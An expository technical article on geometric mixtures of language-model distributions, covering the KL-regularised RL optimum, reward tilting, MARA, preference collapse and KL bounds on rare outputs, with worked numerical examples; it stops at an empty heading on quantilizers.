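# Geometric Mixtures of Language Model Distributions: Reward-Tilted Policies, Guidance and Contrastive Decoding

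## Multiplying probability distributions: definitions and a worked example

A geometric mixture combines several probability distributions by multiplication. For each possible outcome, take the probability that every member of the mixture gives it, raise each of these probabilities to a fixed power, and multiply the results. Then rescale, so that the numbers over all outcomes add up to one. For members p_1, …, p_n with exponents (also called weights) w_1, …, w_n, the mixture is

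p(y) = (1/Z) · p_1(y)^w_1 · p_2(y)^w_2 · … · p_n(y)^w_n

where Z, the normaliser, is the sum of the products over every outcome. Machine-learning researchers also call this a product of experts. Statisticians call it a logarithmic pool when the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

Geometric mixtures appear in many areas of work on large language models. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum is a mixture of this kind, equal to the starting model times an exponentiated reward. Several methods that steer a model during generation, including classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding, compute a geometric mixture at every step. The algebra is the same in each case, though the distributions being combined differ. Much of what matters in practice, such as how concentrated the mixture is and how far it moves from the starting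 model, depends on the exponents.

Before language models existed, statisticians studied multiplying probability distributions as a way to combine the probabilities stated by several experts. Mervyn Stone wrote on the linear opinion pool, a weighted average, in 1961. Genest, Weerahandi and Zidek studied the multiplicative rule in *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling*, and Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Hinton (1999) brought multiplication into machine learning in *Products of Experts*. He credited the statisticians with averaging log-probabilities, but he trained the experts together, whereas earlier work had looked for good weights for existing experts.

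### From tokens to whole responses

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, state that a logit equals the token's log-probability plus a constant that depends on the preceding text but not on the token.

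To write a response the model draws a token, appends it to the text, and draws again. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, note that this procedure samples from a distribution over full sequences, even though computing that distribution directly is infeasible. The link is the chain rule of probability:

P(y_1 … y_T) = P(y_1) · P(y_2 | y_1) · … · P(y_T | y_1 … y_{T−1})

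If a model assigns probability 0.4 to the first token, 0.5 to the second given the first, and 0.9 to the end-of-text marker after both, the whole response has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. One can thus mix two models' next-token distributions or their distributions over whole responses, and the results generally differ.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The base model b, the model to be adjusted, gives them probabilities b = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). A reward r scores the quality of each response, with r = (0, 1, 2, 3), so less likely responses score higher. The average reward under b is 0.75 out of a possible 3.

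### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities measure what a mixture does. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The base model b has an entropy of 1.14 nats, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely responses and 0 for a model that always gives the same response. Sharpening means moving probability towards responses that were already likely, which lowers the entropy.

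The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The order of p and q matters. Take a second model c = (0.01, 0.39, 0.30, 0.30), which almost never gives response A. KL(c‖b) is 0.81 nats while KL(b‖c) is 1.68, and the gap comes from A. Half of the draws from b are A, and each contributes log 50, or 3.9 nats. Draws from c are rarely A, so A has little effect on the average under c.

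### Averaging against multiplying

A linear mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities, Σ w_i p_i(y), with non-negative weights that sum to one. Sampling from it means picking one member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and drawing the response from that member. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a random dictatorship. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, interprets a linear mixture as a logical "or", since one of the members is right, and a geometric mixture as a logical "and", since an outcome has to satisfy all of them.

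With weights of ½ and ½, the linear mixture of b and c gives response A a probability of 0.255, about half of what b alone gives it, while the geometric mixture gives it 0.095. If c gave A a probability of exactly zero, the linear mixture would still produce A a quarter of the time, but the geometric mixture never would. Any model with a positive exponent can therefore rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability, however likely the others make it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) takes the geometric mixture of the forecasts (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) with equal weights and gets roughly (0.03, 0.97), whereas the linear mixture would give the first outcome a probability of about 0.25. The strong influence of low probabilities is useful when they reflect knowledge and harmful when they reflect poor calibration. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering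 Mechanisms* (2026) notes that, when pooling language model forecasts, linear mixtures tend to preserve disagreement, while geometric mixtures are typically sharper but sensitive to probabilities near zero.

*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) motivates multiplying distributions by the sharpness of the result. Its example is a picture of a face, which takes about 35 numbers to describe. Each model in a linear mixture must be broad to cover that whole space, and averaging broad models cannot produce a precise one. In a product, each expert can constrain a few dimensions and leave the others loosely constrained. For sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another number agreement.

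Hinton also pictures a plain product (every exponent equal to 1) as the result of having each expert draw independently and repeating until all the draws match. For b and c, the two draws match 18% of the time, so a match takes between five and six attempts on average, and 64% of matches are response B.

### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Since a logit is a log-probability plus a constant, a weighted sum of logits is a weighted sum of log-probabilities plus another constant:

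Σ w_i ℓ_i(y) = Σ w_i log p_i(y) + constant

The softmax exponentiates the left side, which turns the sum on the right into the product of the p_i(y)^w_i. The constant becomes a factor shared by every outcome, so it cancels when the softmax normalizes. Adding, subtracting or averaging the logits of several models therefore gives a geometric mixture of their distributions.

Merchant and Levy wanted a large model P to behave as if it had no knowledge after a cutoff date, so that it could forecast past events without already knowing the outcomes. They trained two small models, q on text to retain and p on text to forget, and added α times the difference of their logits, q minus p, to the logits of P. The resulting distribution is proportional to P · (q/p)^α, a product with exponents 1 on P, α on q and −α on p. Before normalization, a token's probability rises if it is more likely under q than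 under p, falls if it is less likely, and stays the same if the two are equal.

### The distribution closest to all members

For non-negative weights that sum to one, the geometric mixture is also the answer to an optimisation problem: find the distribution q with the smallest weighted sum of divergences Σ w_i KL(q‖p_i). The proof takes a few lines. By definition, Σ w_i log p_i(y) = log p(y) + log Z, where p is the geometric mixture. Write out the weighted sum for an arbitrary q, using the fact that the weights sum to one:

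Σ w_i KL(q‖p_i) = Σ q(y) [ log q(y) − Σ w_i log p_i(y) ]

= Σ q(y) [ log q(y) − log p(y) − log Z ]

= KL(q‖p) − log Z

The term −log Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p) reaches its minimum of zero when q = p, so the smallest possible weighted sum is −log Z. For b and c with equal weights, Z is 0.747 and the minimum is 0.29 nats. The linear mixture gives 0.41 nats.

The geometric mixture minimises Σ w_i KL(q‖p_i), whereas the linear mixture minimises Σ w_i KL(p_i‖q). *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* traces this difference to the asymmetry of KL. When q comes first, the average is taken over q, so any probability that q places where a member has almost none adds a large term to the sum. This is why a single member can veto an outcome in the geometric mixture by giving it almost no probability. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments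 via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the KL(q‖p_i) direction "zero-forcing" and derives the geometric solution with a Lagrange multiplier for agents that pool their beliefs about a target.

The identity above holds for every q, including the true distribution of the data. For that q, it implies that the geometric mixture is closer to the truth than its members are on average, by exactly log(1/Z). Hinton used this result to explain why it helps to combine very different experts: the more they disagree, the smaller Z is, and so the larger the improvement. The mixture can still be further from the truth than its best member.

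Ortega states the optimisation for any positive weights, and there it needs a correction. Multiplying all the weights by two doubles the objective and leaves its minimum where it was, so the solution must have the exponents w_i divided by their sum. To get exponents with some other total W, the objective needs one more term:

Σ w_i KL(q‖p_i) + (W − 1) H(q)

The geometric mixture with exponents w_i minimises this objective for any real exponents, including negative ones, as long as every probability is positive. When W is above 1, the extra term penalises entropy, which makes the solution sharper.

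### What the exponents control

The sum W is the total exponent. If all members are the same distribution p, the mixture is p raised to the power W and rescaled, so a total of 1 returns p unchanged. This property is considered close to obligatory in opinion pooling. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) includes it as an axiom called unanimity preservation, and *Conflations of Probability Distributions* calls it a natural requirement for expert opinions. A total above 1 sharpens the distribution. For example, squaring b gives (0.685, 0.247, 0.062, 0.007) and cuts the entropy from 1.14 to 0.81 nats. A total of 0 gives all four responses a probability of 0.25, and totals between 0 and 1 partly flatten the distribution. Hinton remarks that giving an expert a weight of 100 is equivalent to having 100 copies of it.

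The sum of the exponents determines how many times shared evidence counts. If every distribution is updated on the same new evidence before pooling, exponents that sum to 1 give the same result as pooling first and updating the pool once. If they sum to 2, the evidence counts twice.

A negative exponent means dividing by that distribution. This is useful when K observers start from the same prior and see independent evidence, because multiplying their posteriors counts the prior K times. Koliander and colleagues show that the correct rule also multiplies by the prior raised to the power 1 − K, which removes the extra copies and brings the total exponent back to 1. They also define a version with arbitrary real weights, in which the reference distribution takes whatever exponent makes the total 1.

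Dividing by a distribution creates the opposite problem to the veto. An outcome that is nearly impossible under a member with a negative exponent gets a very large boost. With exponent 2 on b and −1 on c, response A ends up at 98.8% because its probability under c, 0.01, is in the denominator.

When a mixture has two members and its exponents sum to 1, the exponents can be written as 1 − λ and λ, so λ alone determines the mixture. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture interpolates between the members. When λ is above 1, the first exponent is negative and the mixture extrapolates past the second member, away from the first. For example, the odds of D against A are 1 to 10 under the first member, b, and 30 to 1 under the second, c. In the mixture, they are 1.7 to 1 at λ = ½ and 9,000 to 1 at λ = 2.

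| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model b | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.14 |
| Second model c | 0.010 | 0.390 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.14 |
| Linear mixture, weights ½ and ½ | 0.255 | 0.345 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 1.36 |
| Geometric, exponents ½ and ½ | 0.095 | 0.458 | 0.284 | 0.164 | 1.23 |
| Geometric, exponents 1 and 1 | 0.027 | 0.643 | 0.247 | 0.082 | 0.93 |
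| Geometric, exponents −1 on b and 2 on c | <0.001 | 0.174 | 0.206 | 0.619 | 0.93 |

Interpolation here gives a distribution flatter than either member, so multiplying does not by itself produce sharpness. The plain product is sharper, with exponents that sum to 2. The extrapolation in the last row is as sharp as the plain product even though its exponents sum to 1, and it gives the highest probability to D, a response that neither model ranks first. When the exponents sum to 1, the mixture preserves any probability ratio between two responses that both models share, but extrapolation can still amplify the models' differences without limit.

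### Two bell curves

Normal distributions show the same behaviour without tables. Williams et al. (2001), in *Products of Gaussians*, start from the fact that a product of bell curves is again a bell curve. If two of them have means μ_1 and μ_2 and the same variance σ², completing the square in the exponent gives a mixture with

mean = (w_1 μ_1 + w_2 μ_2) / (w_1 + w_2) and variance = σ² / (w_1 + w_2)

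In this example, two Gaussians have means 0 and 4, and both have variance 1. Multiplying them with weights of ½ and ½ gives a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, whereas a linear mixture would have peaks at 0 and 4 and a dip at 2. Weights of 1 and 1 also give a mean of 2, but halve the variance. A weight of −1 on the first and 2 on the second gives a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 8, beyond both original means. Typical draws from it are about four standard deviations from the nearer original mean.

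The variance is unchanged in that last case only because the two Gaussians have equal variances. In general, the precision of the mixture (one over its variance) is w_1/σ_1² + w_2/σ_2², so dividing by a narrower Gaussian widens the result, and dividing by one that is narrow enough makes the precision negative. The product then grows without limit in both directions, so it cannot be normalised. Koliander and colleagues rule this out by requiring the ratios in their formula to be bounded. Over a finite vocabulary, the product can always be normalised if every token has a positive probability, but a very small probability in a denominator can still make one token dominate.

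## Training with a KL penalty: the base model times an exponentiated reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model by sampling responses from it, scoring them, and changing its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is called the reward. It can come from a model trained on human comparisons between responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In the standard formulation, the trained model π, usually called the policy, maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model b:

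J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖b)

The objective subtracts β from a policy's average reward for each nat of divergence from the base model b. Suppose β is 1 and the four responses from the first section have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The base model scores 0.75, its average reward, because it has no penalty. A policy that always gives response D earns the top reward of 3, but its divergence from b is log 20, or about 3.00 nats, so it scores almost zero. The best policy scores 1.23.

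### Deriving the optimum

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β ( log( π(y)/b(y) ) + 1 ) − μ = 0

and therefore

log( π(y)/b(y) ) = r(y)/β − (μ + β)/β

The last term is the same for every response. After exponentiation it becomes a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes its value:

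π*(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ b(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so π* is its only maximizer. A response with zero probability under b still has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a shorter proof, which also covers policies that are not optimal. By the definition of π*, log b(y) + r(y)/β equals log π*(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

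J(π) = −β E_π[ log π(y) − log b(y) − r(y)/β ]

= −β E_π[ log π(y) − log π*(y) − log Z ]

= β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The policy π* achieves the highest possible value, β log Z, and every other policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to matching π*, a fixed target distribution. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls this target the reward-tilted reference, and "reference model" is the usual name for b in this literature.

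| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 0.89 |

Tilting can flatten a distribution as well as sharpen it. In this example, the reward is higher for responses that b rarely gives, so a mild tilt evens out the probabilities and raises the entropy. Entropy falls below the base model's only when the tilt is strong enough to concentrate probability on D. If the most likely responses also had the highest rewards, any tilt would sharpen the distribution.

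### In what sense this is a geometric mixture

The second factor, exp(r(y)/β), is an exponentiated reward rather than a trained model, but over a finite list of responses we can write it in terms of a distribution. Let q(y) be exp(r(y)) divided by its sum over the list, which here gives q = (0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64). The optimum is then proportional to b(y) · q(y)^(1/β), a geometric mixture of b and q with exponents 1 and 1/β.

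The total exponent is 1 + 1/β, or 2 when β is 1, but it is less meaningful here than in a mixture of two language models. The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged but changes q and the total exponent. When the reward is a log-probability under a language model, possibly the base model itself, the second factor is a power of that model's distribution.

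Some training methods add a bonus for entropy, η H(π), to the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to

b(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The bonus lowers the exponent on the base model below 1, which flattens the base distribution before the reward is applied. With β = η = ½, the four probabilities are (0.07, 0.16, 0.30, 0.47), compared with (0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29) for a KL penalty of 1 and no bonus. Both cases divide the reward by 1, so the difference comes entirely from the exponent on b.

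### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or responses if several tie. They call this distribution collapse and cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent or less diverse. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this, because the optimum itself is degenerate.

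They read the optimum with the penalty as an application of Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Their appendix assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

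To apply this to the four responses, we first subtract 3 from every reward, which does not change the optimum. The values of exp(r) become 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. We then draw responses from b and keep each one with probability exp(r). About 17% of the draws are kept, and these follow the β = 1 row of the table exactly. Fan describes a supervised method with the same target, which samples from b, weights each response by exp(r/β), and trains on the weighted examples as usual.

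Korbak and colleagues value this Bayesian view because it separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it, and either choice can be wrong on its own. They also argue that penalised reinforcement learning works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. As evidence, they point out that Generative Distributional Control, which fits a model to a target distribution without a reinforcement learning objective, gets comparable results, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

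### How the optimum changes the odds

The normaliser cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves an exact formula for their odds:

log( π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) ) = log( b(y_1)/b(y_2) ) + ( r(y_1) − r(y_2) )/β

The optimal policy's log-odds between two outputs are the base model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Under b, the odds of D against A are 1 to 10. D's reward is 3 higher than A's, so the optimal policy's odds are about 2 to 1 at β = 1 and 40 to 1 at β = 0.5.

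GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to explain why reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's outputs. If two responses are equally likely under b and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the one with the higher reward is e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A reward difference of 0.1 could easily be noise in a reward model.

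When the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the optimum keeps the base model's odds at every β. Correct answers usually have equal rewards in mathematics training, where each one earns 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. If b gives one correct solution a much higher probability than another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of diversity, but "collapse" seems too strong a word, since the optimum keeps all the variety the base model had among correct answers.

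If the less likely of two responses under b has the higher reward, the two become equally likely only when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability under b. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two groups of good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the four-response example, A and D are equally likely at β = 1.30, but C and D are equally likely at β = 0.91, so no single β makes all the good responses equally likely.

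Reversing the KL penalty changes the formula but solves little. With KL(b‖π), the optimal policy is β b(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, and this is not a geometric mixture. For the four responses at β = 1 it gives (0.16, 0.14, 0.14, 0.56). Responses with equal rewards still keep their odds under the base model. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings both directions tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region.

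### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

Their remedy changes the reward and leaves the penalty alone. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response that b considers most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Each response at or above it receives

r̄(y) = r(z) + β ( log b(z) − log b(y) )

Multiplying b(y) by exp(r̄(y)/β) cancels b(y) and leaves b(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. In the mixture, the base model has exponent 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. With τ = 2 and β = 0.5, the four-response optimum changes from (0.02, 0.07, 0.26, 0.65) to (0.03, 0.12, 0.43, 0.43). The average reward falls from 2.55 to 2.26 because the method ignores differences in reward above the threshold.

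GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in three settings. In the simplest, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded it for any correctly formatted answer. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. Many of the MARA runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

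For open-ended questions, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with one reward model and tested it on separate prompts with another. They compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
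| MARA, KL(π‖b) penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL(b‖π) penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA has the highest test rewards and the highest n-gram scores, which measure variety in wording. The evidence for variety in meaning is weaker. Every trained model scores below the base model on semantic diversity. The standard errors on the count of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the second MARA variant clearly differs from the baselines on that count.

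The last test was in drug discovery, using language models that write molecules as text and a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm in that field, raised the number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. At a stricter reward threshold, the counts rose from 1,614 to 1,796 and from 1,098 to 1,235. These gains are roughly as large as the standard deviations across five random seeds, and with a different setting of one REINVENT hyperparameter, the baseline did better on the second task at the stricter threshold (1,488 against 1,404). Broader measures of chemical diversity hardly changed.

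None of these experiments fully tests MARA's main risk. The exponent on b normally suppresses strange texts that the reward model overrates, but MARA sets that exponent to zero above a reward threshold. For long texts, the resulting uniform distribution over everything above the threshold includes these overrated texts.

### Preference collapse

RLHF usually assumes that rewards encode how often people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers y_1 to y_2 is exp(r(y_1)) divided by exp(r(y_1)) + exp(r(y_2)), so the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are therefore the human preference odds times the base model's odds. If 70% of people prefer the second of two answers but the base model gives the first 99 times as often, the optimal policy still gives the first about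 98% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse. It occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the target itself is biased. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove it either.

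Xiao and colleagues measured how extreme the base model's odds are in practice by sampling pairs of responses from the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The model's relative preference between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a text's probability shrinks exponentially as it gets longer. This also limits what the measurement shows about opinions. Each opinion can be worded in many ways, so two strings can have very different probabilities even if the opinions they express are about equally common.

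To correct this, they ask which penalty would make the policy match human preferences exactly, so that π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r). They solve a differential equation and find that the penalty must be log π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Averaged over the policy, this amounts to an entropy bonus. The optimum is then the distribution q defined above, which does not depend on the base model.

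Training towards q alone failed. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns its text high probability, and high values here went with unnatural text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, it was 7.15, compared with 5.48. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most possible strings are meaningless and that the reward model may not score them sensibly. Normally, the base model's exponent of 1 keeps such strings improbable.

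They therefore use the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under b is at least some threshold α, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. As in MARA, the exponent on b is 0 for some responses and 1 for the others, but it depends on the base model's probability instead of the reward. The threshold can distort preferences. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the optimum for the four responses is (0.08, 0.22, 0.61, 0.08). Response D's base probability falls just below the threshold, so D ends up far less likely than C, although the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer D.

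Xiao and colleagues measured the divergence between each trained model's pairwise preferences and those of the reward model. Their conditional method lowered it by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. Well over half of the divergence remained in both models.

Xiao and colleagues treat the base model's influence as a bias to remove, while Korbak and colleagues treat it as a prior worth keeping. Which view is better depends largely on what the base model's probabilities represent. Its preference for grammatical sentences is knowledge that the reward model lacks, but its preference for one opinion over another may reflect only what was common in its training text.

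### Several base models

A developer may want to keep a policy close to several models at once, for example models trained on different data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) replaces the penalty with a weighted sum, β Σ α_i KL(π‖b_i), whose weights α_i sum to one. The identity from the first section applies directly: the weighted sum of divergences equals the divergence from the geometric mixture of the b_i, plus a constant. The problem therefore reduces to one with a single base model, and the optimum is

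π*(y) = (1/Z) · b_1(y)^α_1 · … · b_K(y)^α_K · exp(r(y)/β)

Le and colleagues had earlier optimised a lower bound on this objective, which led to a different combination of the base models, a weighted harmonic mean.

With b and the second model c from the first section as base models, weights of ½ each and β = 1, the optimum is (0.01, 0.18, 0.31, 0.49), compared with (0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29) when b is the only base model. Response A drops to 0.01 because its probability under c is low. With the KL terms reversed, the b_i enter as a linear mixture instead, and a low probability under one model can't suppress a response by itself. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether either version trains better models.

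### How much current training uses the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues, who first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when the policy had moved too little. According to Lambert, developers later returned to a small constant β, such as the 0.05 in the current code of open-instruct, an open training library.

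Many recipes for training reasoning models on automatically checked answers have no KL penalty. In 2026 the penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 don't include one. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. They are now concerned instead with drift between the policy being trained and the slightly older or numerically different copy that generates its samples.

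These results weaken the empirical half of Korbak and colleagues' argument, which is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the reward rose over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. He considers the run healthy. He attributes the change partly to the reward, since automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

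As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the base model restricted to the highest-reward responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. At β = 0, every distribution over those responses is optimal, so the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

A policy trained with the KL penalty may not reach π*. Fan notes that PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates for the penalised objective. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent π*. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and π* can involve odds too extreme to estimate from any realistic number of samples when β = 0.001.

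The experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 shows that training can miss the optimum in an unexpected direction. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. Runs that dropped one answer entirely moved away from those odds, unless the base model almost never gave that answer. Any run that settled on 2, which the base model gave less often than 1, reached a policy that is not optimal for any positive β.

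## How far a reward moves the model from its base, and when the penalty fails

The larger λ = 1/β is, the further the optimal policy lies from the base model, and the distance has an exact formula. Let π_λ be the policy proportional to b(y) exp(λ r(y)), and let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of its normaliser:

ψ(λ) = log Σ b(y) exp(λ r(y))

By definition, log(π_λ(y)/b(y)) = λ r(y) − ψ(λ). Averaging both sides over π_λ gives the KL divergence on the left and λ times the average reward, minus ψ(λ), on the right. That average reward is the derivative ψ′(λ), because differentiating the logarithm weights each reward by its probability under π_λ. Therefore

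KL(π_λ‖b) = λ ψ′(λ) − ψ(λ)

The derivative of the divergence with respect to λ is λψ″(λ), because the two ψ′ terms cancel. Since ψ″(λ) is the variance of the reward under π_λ, the divergence grows quickly while the policy still gives responses with very different rewards, and levels off once nearly all its responses have the same reward.

For small λ the variance is close to its value under b, so integrating the slope gives KL ≈ λ² Var_b(r)/2. The average reward rises by about λ Var_b(r), which is roughly the square root of 2 · Var_b(r) · KL. The reward gained per nat of divergence is therefore largest when the divergence is small. Raising the average by a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 0.005 nats.

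In the four-response example, the variance of the reward under b is 0.79.

| λ | β | Average reward | Variance of reward under π_λ | KL from b (nats) | λ² Var_b(r)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.49 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 2.72 | 6.30 |

As λ grows, the approximation is at first too low, because the tilt raises the variance, but by λ = 4 it is far too high. The true curve levels off at −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats, the value found earlier for a policy that always gives response D.

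The same curve describes mixtures of two language models. If the reward is r = log(a/b) for some second model a, then π_λ is proportional to b^(1−λ) · a^λ, which is b at λ = 0 and a at λ = 1. The divergence from b never falls as λ increases, so an interpolation between the two is never farther from the base than a is. Extrapolation beyond λ = 1 can move farther from the base than a. With the second model c from the first section, the divergence from b is 0.41 nats at λ = ½, 0.81 at λ = 1 and 1.53 at λ = 2.

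### What a small divergence guarantees about rare events

Developers often want a guarantee that a response which the base model almost never gives will remain rare. A limit on the KL divergence provides only a weak one. Take any set of responses that has probability ε under b and p under the policy. Sorting responses into those inside the set and those outside it cannot increase the divergence, so

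p log(p/ε) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−ε)) ≤ KL(π‖b)

If an event has a base probability of one in a million, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows the policy to raise that probability to about 1.2%, and 1 nat allows about 9.5%. A policy can therefore stay close to b on average while one response becomes tens of thousands of times more likely.

The optimal policy under a bounded reward satisfies a stricter limit, on each response separately. Its normaliser Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, so

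π*(y)/b(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

In the four-response example at β = 1, the limit is e³, or about 20, while the largest actual factor is 5.9, for response D. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least exp(E_b[r]/β), so a response can become more likely only if its reward is above the base model's average.

The strength of this protection depends on β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 2.7 at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 it can reach e²⁰, or 485 million. Suppose one response has a base probability of one in a billion and earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. At β = 0.05 the optimal policy produces that response about a third of the time, so if the reward is a mistake, the penalty does almost nothing to limit its effect.

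### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

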